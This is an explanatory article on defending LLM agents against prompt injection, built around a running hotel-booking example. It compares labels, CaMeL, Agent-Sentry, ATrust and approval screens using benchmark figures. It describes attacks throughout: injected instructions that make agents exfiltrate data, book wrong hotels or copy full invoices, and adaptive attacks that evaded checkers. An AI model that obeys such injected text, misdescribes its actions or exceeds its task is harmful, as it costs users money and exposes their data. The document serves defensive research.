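| Protection | Successful attacks through descriptions | Successful attacks through returned content |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69/80 | 42/80 |
| Labels only | 71/80 | 38/80 |
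| Removal of content by rule | 25/80 | 2/80 |
| A separate agent that reads the content | 0/80 | 2/80 |

Labels alone had almost no effect, and the small differences in both columns could be due to chance. Any script on the page received a valid credential when it registered a tool, so a hostile tool could look trustworthy. The browser also assigned the label at registration, before the tool had returned any content.

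A rule that replaced returned content with a placeholder worked much better because the software did not have to recognize an attack. Such a rule suits a tool whose response the agent doesn't need, but the hotel assistant needs to see the price its price tool returns.

The separate agent could read and judge the content but could not call tools. It let through as many attacks in returned content as removal did, and it stopped all the attacks in descriptions. Most of the remaining failures happened because the main agent called a hostile tool based on its name, before the tool had returned any text to check. In another test, an attacker who knew the separate agent's instructions and could see which attempts worked got 15 of 16 attacks past its check of descriptions.

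Another experiment shows why a label has to stay with the content. A tool returned instructions for a bank transfer, and the agent then moved to another page. Removing the tool at that point lowered attack success only from 80% to 70%, because its text was still in the conversation history. No attack succeeded when the full system also withdrew trust from the tool's text. The full system included the separate agent, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement.

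### What the current specifications require

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires live systems to use encrypted connections and servers to authenticate every request. Clients should verify the server's certificate to help confirm that they have reached the right server. These measures protect the connection, but they don't add a signature to the message for a third agent to check later.

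Signing an Agent Card is optional. The signature is included in the card, so a client can check a copy it got from a catalog. Clients should verify at least one signature before trusting a card and must not use expired or revoked keys to do so. In AG2, a server signs its card only if the developer supplies a signer.

The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees A2A, describes signed cards as a form of "cryptographic identity verification". On the foundation's site, Ghumare adds that the client must still decide whether to trust the organization behind the key. A card's signature can include the address of the public key, so an impostor could copy a card, sign it with its own key and link to that key. A client can prevent this by using a store of trusted keys, which the specification permits but does not require.

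A2A does not define a procedure for signing messages, task updates or artifacts, but developers can add one through the protocol's extensions. The specification includes an example of an extension that lists an artifact's sources, with the address, access date and relevant passage for each. This would give an orchestrator a provenance record, but the record would come from the same agent that wrote the artifact.

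The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has no built-in message signing. The NSA explained in May 2026 that the protocol relies on encrypted connections and cannot itself check whether a message has been altered. The July changes to MCP did not add signing, but developers can add signatures to messages.

MCP may eventually get more useful labels. In March, the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog described several open proposals for labels showing whether a tool reads private data, exposes the agent to untrusted content or can send data out. A client could use these labels to prevent any one session from doing all three. They would describe tools rather than individual responses, so a client could not use them to identify a poisoned web page. But it would not need to know which page was poisoned if it restricted every session exposed to untrusted content.

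## Limiting what a redirected agent can do

Restricting every session that has read untrusted content limits the damage from undetected attacks. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose a general rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable security guarantees, so they describe six designs that trade some flexibility for security.

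### Fixing the plan before reading

In one of these designs, plan-then-execute, the model lists its tool calls before it reads any outside text. In the Porto example, the assistant would plan to look up the hotels, book the cheapest refundable room and report back. If a price result contained a command to buy insurance, the software would not carry it out, because it runs only the calls on the list.

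The result can still change the details of those calls. If the price tool falsely lists the Alba as full, the assistant books the Corvo and the user pays €93 more, even though the assistant follows its plan. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also warn that a hotel's description could make a booking agent put the user's personal data in the comments field.

An attacker may also be able to misuse the tools in the agent's plan. If the plan is only to find and move files, outside text could still get the agent to move private files to a public drive.

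### Separating the model that reads from the one that acts

The dual LLM design, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, uses a privileged model that plans and calls tools but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads that text. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's results by name, such as "chosen hotel", and an ordinary program fills in the actual value when it makes the call.

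A simpler version uses a separate quarantined model for each document and restricts each model's answer to a fixed format. For each hotel page, the model might return only a price and whether the room is refundable. A poisoned page could then misstate its own hotel's terms but not another hotel's.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, turns the plan into a program:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes the program in a restricted form of Python.
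2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs information from untrusted text, the quarantined model extracts it.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, and checks these labels against a security policy before each tool call.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting guarantee control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can determine which of the program's existing branches the agent takes, but it can't add a new one. If the program says to book the next cheapest refundable hotel when the first is full, a false report that the Alba is full will still make the agent book the Corvo.

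The guarantee also assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy. The privileged model reads them before it writes the program, so a poisoned description could affect the plan itself.

### Passing requests between protected agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several protected agents work together. They built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection, and asked it to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider.

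The database agent and the orchestrator both kept to their plans. But the orchestrator included the summary, which contained the planted instruction, in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it planned an extra step and emailed the data to the outsider.

They prove that this weakness is general, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for. If an orchestrator can put a tool's output into a request to another agent, the second agent's plan can depend on that output, no matter how well each agent is protected on its own.

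Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into instructions and data. The instructions must not depend on any tool output, and the receiving agent's planning model can't see the data. In tests of five models with 949 attacks each, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separately protected agents and never with multi-CaMeL. These attacks seldom exploited the weakness between agents, so the 0.2% is weak evidence of how often an attacker who targets it would succeed. The software can also miss some indirect ways a value depends on untrusted data.

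In the Porto example, the assistant would ask the travel agent to book the hotel named in the attached data, without putting the name in the instruction. This works only if the travel agent's company uses the same method.

### What a fixed plan costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL and Multi-CaMeL on 112 tasks about managing industrial equipment. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by a further 0.85 points for the two strongest. The researchers ran CaMeL without any policies on data, and such policies could have blocked more legitimate work.

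Most of the failures happened because the task turned out, partway through, to need a step that was not in the plan. In other cases, a sub-agent could not find the requested data and returned something similar, which the program used without checking it. A fixed plan can therefore cause mistakes even without an attacker. For example, the travel agent might return rooms for the wrong weekend, and a program that did not check the dates would book one.

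The drop in completed tasks is much larger when the agent has to follow legitimate instructions it finds during a task. AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 tasks involving shopping, daily life and GitHub, includes many such instructions. Zhang and Lu (2026) report in *ATrust* that CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any of five models, even without an attack. The models ranged from GPT-4o-mini to Kimi-K2.5, so a stronger planner might do better.

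### Restricting tools and sensitive actions

Developers can also limit the harm by giving each agent only the tools its job requires. In the Porto example, the agent that reads hotel pages doesn't need a payment tool. Restricting tools by role had only a modest effect on attacks through tool outputs in Paul and Nandy's tests. An agent often needs the same tool the attacker wants to use. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an agent with permission to send email can leak private data in a plausible message.

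Rules can also restrict how an agent uses a tool. Suppose the user sets a limit of €450 for the stay. The assistant could book the Alba for €420, but a false report that the Alba was full could not make it spend €513 at the Corvo. The limit would also block the Corvo if the Alba really did add €40 a night and the Corvo was the right choice. The assistant would then have to ask the user.

Lists of permitted values have a similar problem. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) describes an email address that was a legitimate recipient in some test tasks and the attacker's target in others. Including the address in the list allows the attack, but leaving it out blocks legitimate work. In the paper's tests, Progent, which enforces written rules for tools and values, blocked 97.7% of attacks but allowed only 69.2% of harmless runs.

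Software can avoid this problem by checking where a value came from, as long as reliable labels stay attached to the content. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives the example of a rule that lets an agent send an email only if the subject and body are trusted. If the system tracks every dependency correctly, changing untrusted data cannot affect the subject or body of any email the agent sends.

A rule this strict would prevent every booking in Porto, because the choice of hotel depends on outside prices. A more practical rule would let untrusted data influence the choice of hotel but require the payment details to come from the booking platform's own records. The attacker could not redirect the payment to another account, but a false price could still make the agent book the wrong hotel.

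### Learning limits from past runs

Agent-Sentry, the system that Sequeira and colleagues developed, learns an agent's normal behavior from recorded runs. It checks each action in up to three stages:

1. A classifier compares the sequence of tool calls and the sources of their values with earlier runs. It allows the action, blocks it or marks it as uncertain.
2. For uncertain actions, the software checks whether sensitive values, such as account numbers, appeared in earlier harmless runs and came from a trusted source.
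3. If this does not settle the matter, a language model judges whether the action fits the user's request.

Booking a room after looking up prices would be normal for the hotel assistant, while sending passport details to a stranger would not. But a booking at the Corvo based on a false report has the same pattern as any other booking, so Agent-Sentry would probably allow it. The researchers acknowledge that Agent-Sentry can miss a realistic fake invoice. It also checks only actions, so it would not stop the assistant from falsely telling the user that the Alba is full.

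The Agent-Sentry paper compares the system with other defenses on tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn. It tests one version with a trained classifier and another with rules derived from recorded runs.

| Defense | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs allowed | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 99.3% | 31.0% | 26.60 s |
| Progent | 88.4% | 93.7% | 4.26 s |
| Agent-Sentry, rules tested on the runs used to derive them | 94.3% | 95.1% | 5.46 s |
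| Agent-Sentry, rules tested on other runs | 93.2% | 87.1% | 5.46 s |
| Agent-Sentry, trained classifier tested on other runs | 91.2% | 69.1% | 4.30 s |

Sequeira and colleagues emphasize the 94.3% and 95.1% results. They consider the comparison fair because the other systems' rules also covered the whole benchmark. The results on other runs are a better guide to how Agent-Sentry would handle new requests.

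The trained classifier did much better on a larger dataset that the researchers created. On that dataset, Agent-Sentry blocked 96.8% of attacks, allowed 96.4% of harmless runs, and needed the language model for only 3.1% of its decisions. But when they trained it on that dataset and tested it on the original benchmark tasks, it allowed only 64.4% of harmless runs, so past runs are less useful when the agent's work changes.

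Agent-Sentry also relies on the agent to report where each value came from. It checks some of these reports, but a hijacked agent might still get false ones past it. The tests replayed recorded runs, so they do not show how well Agent-Sentry would withstand an attacker who adapted to its decisions.

### Letting in only what the task needs

ATrust is designed to avoid the rigidity of a fixed plan. At first, it treats only the user's request as trusted. After each tool call, a small language model divides the result into passages and marks each one as relevant or irrelevant to the task. ATrust adds the relevant information to a record that guides the agent's next step and the small model's later judgments. It leaves out irrelevant passages, whether malicious or harmless.

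Zhang and Lu tested ATrust on AgentDyn's 560 attacks, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. They also tried two adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defense in mind. One used an automated method to improve the attack text, and the other added a false claim that the outside sources were trustworthy and useful.

| Test with GPT-4o-mini | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
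| No defense, original attacks | 50.19% | 37.02% |
| ATrust, original attacks | 3.61% | 46.20% |
| ATrust, automated adaptive attack | 8.26% | 38.94% |
| ATrust, false claim of trustworthiness | 12.11% | 38.35% |

Without attacks, the share of completed tasks fell from 45.00% to 43.33% with ATrust, a difference of one task in 60. In a separate measurement with GPT-4o, ATrust used 9% to 16% more tokens than an undefended agent. By these measures, ATrust has much smaller drawbacks than a fixed plan.

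The false claim was one handwritten sentence, yet it more than tripled the attack success rate. Adaptive testing has generally shown that results on a fixed set of attacks overstate how well a defense will resist an attacker who knows about it. The 50.19% success rate without a defense is for the original attacks, so the table does not show how much ATrust reduced the success of the adaptive ones.

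GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024. On the newer Kimi-K2.5, the original attacks succeeded 11.65% of the time without a defense and 1.30% with ATrust. The researchers did not try the adaptive attacks on that model.

ATrust checks whether information is relevant but does not check whether it is true. It would probably accept a false report that the Alba is full, because the report is highly relevant to the booking. The assistant would need to check the hotel's own records to catch the error.

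### Asking the user through a separate channel

Many agents ask the user to approve payments and other sensitive actions. If the agent writes the approval request, a hijacked agent can make a harmful action look harmless. It is safer for ordinary software to build the request from the actual tool call and show it on a screen that the model cannot change.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much information such a screen should give. In one scenario, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Injected text leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so an ordinary approval request would not reveal the problem.

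The researchers designed a screen that shows the user's original restriction and explains that the file contains data from the full invoices. A separate monitor records these facts, so they don't depend on the agent's account. Eighty volunteers, 20 for each type of screen, made 960 decisions in total.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
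|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Arranging those facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points was also consistent with no effect. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions. In a separate test, the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so some violations would never appear on the screen.

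For the Porto booking, the screen should show the Corvo's name, the total of €513 and the price tool's report that the Alba is full, so that the user could check with the Alba. A screen that showed only the Corvo's details would give the user no reason for doubt. The separate channel keeps the agent from misdescribing its action, but it cannot correct a false price.

### When approval becomes a habit

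People who have to approve many actions often stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the approval rate alone does not show carelessness. In a test with 1,053 paid participants, Anthropic put a clearly dangerous command in one request partway through each session. Only 13.6% of participants rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

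The participants were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users. But other research describes the same habit. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped the review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports involving agents and files. In 80 of those, actions went ahead under automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid hundreds of requests per session.

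An automated reviewer does not get tired, and Anthropic's blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same test. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, but 89% is far higher than 13.6%. In August 2026, the company began making the reviewer the default for most individual and team plans. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, automated review also reduced attack success on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. Automated reviewers can still make mistakes, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

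Users could also set rules in advance, but Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that this gave weaker protection than reviewing each action. In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent that sometimes went beyond its task. One group decided whether to allow each action, another relied on an automated reviewer, and a third chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for types of action such as spending money. The rules reduced approval requests from 18.0 to 10.9 per person, but the share of unwanted actions blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than in the group that reviewed each action.

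The main reason was that people in this group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved many of the unwanted actions, including 133 of the 148 that went ahead. No attacker was involved. Supervision did not reliably take less time overall once Yan included the time spent setting the rules.

Users may consider an agent's questions more carefully if it asks fewer, more important ones. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans its coding agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. That may be because plans need correction more often, rather than because users read them more carefully. Still, the hotel assistant would do better to ask once, just before it pays, than to request approval for every price it looks up.
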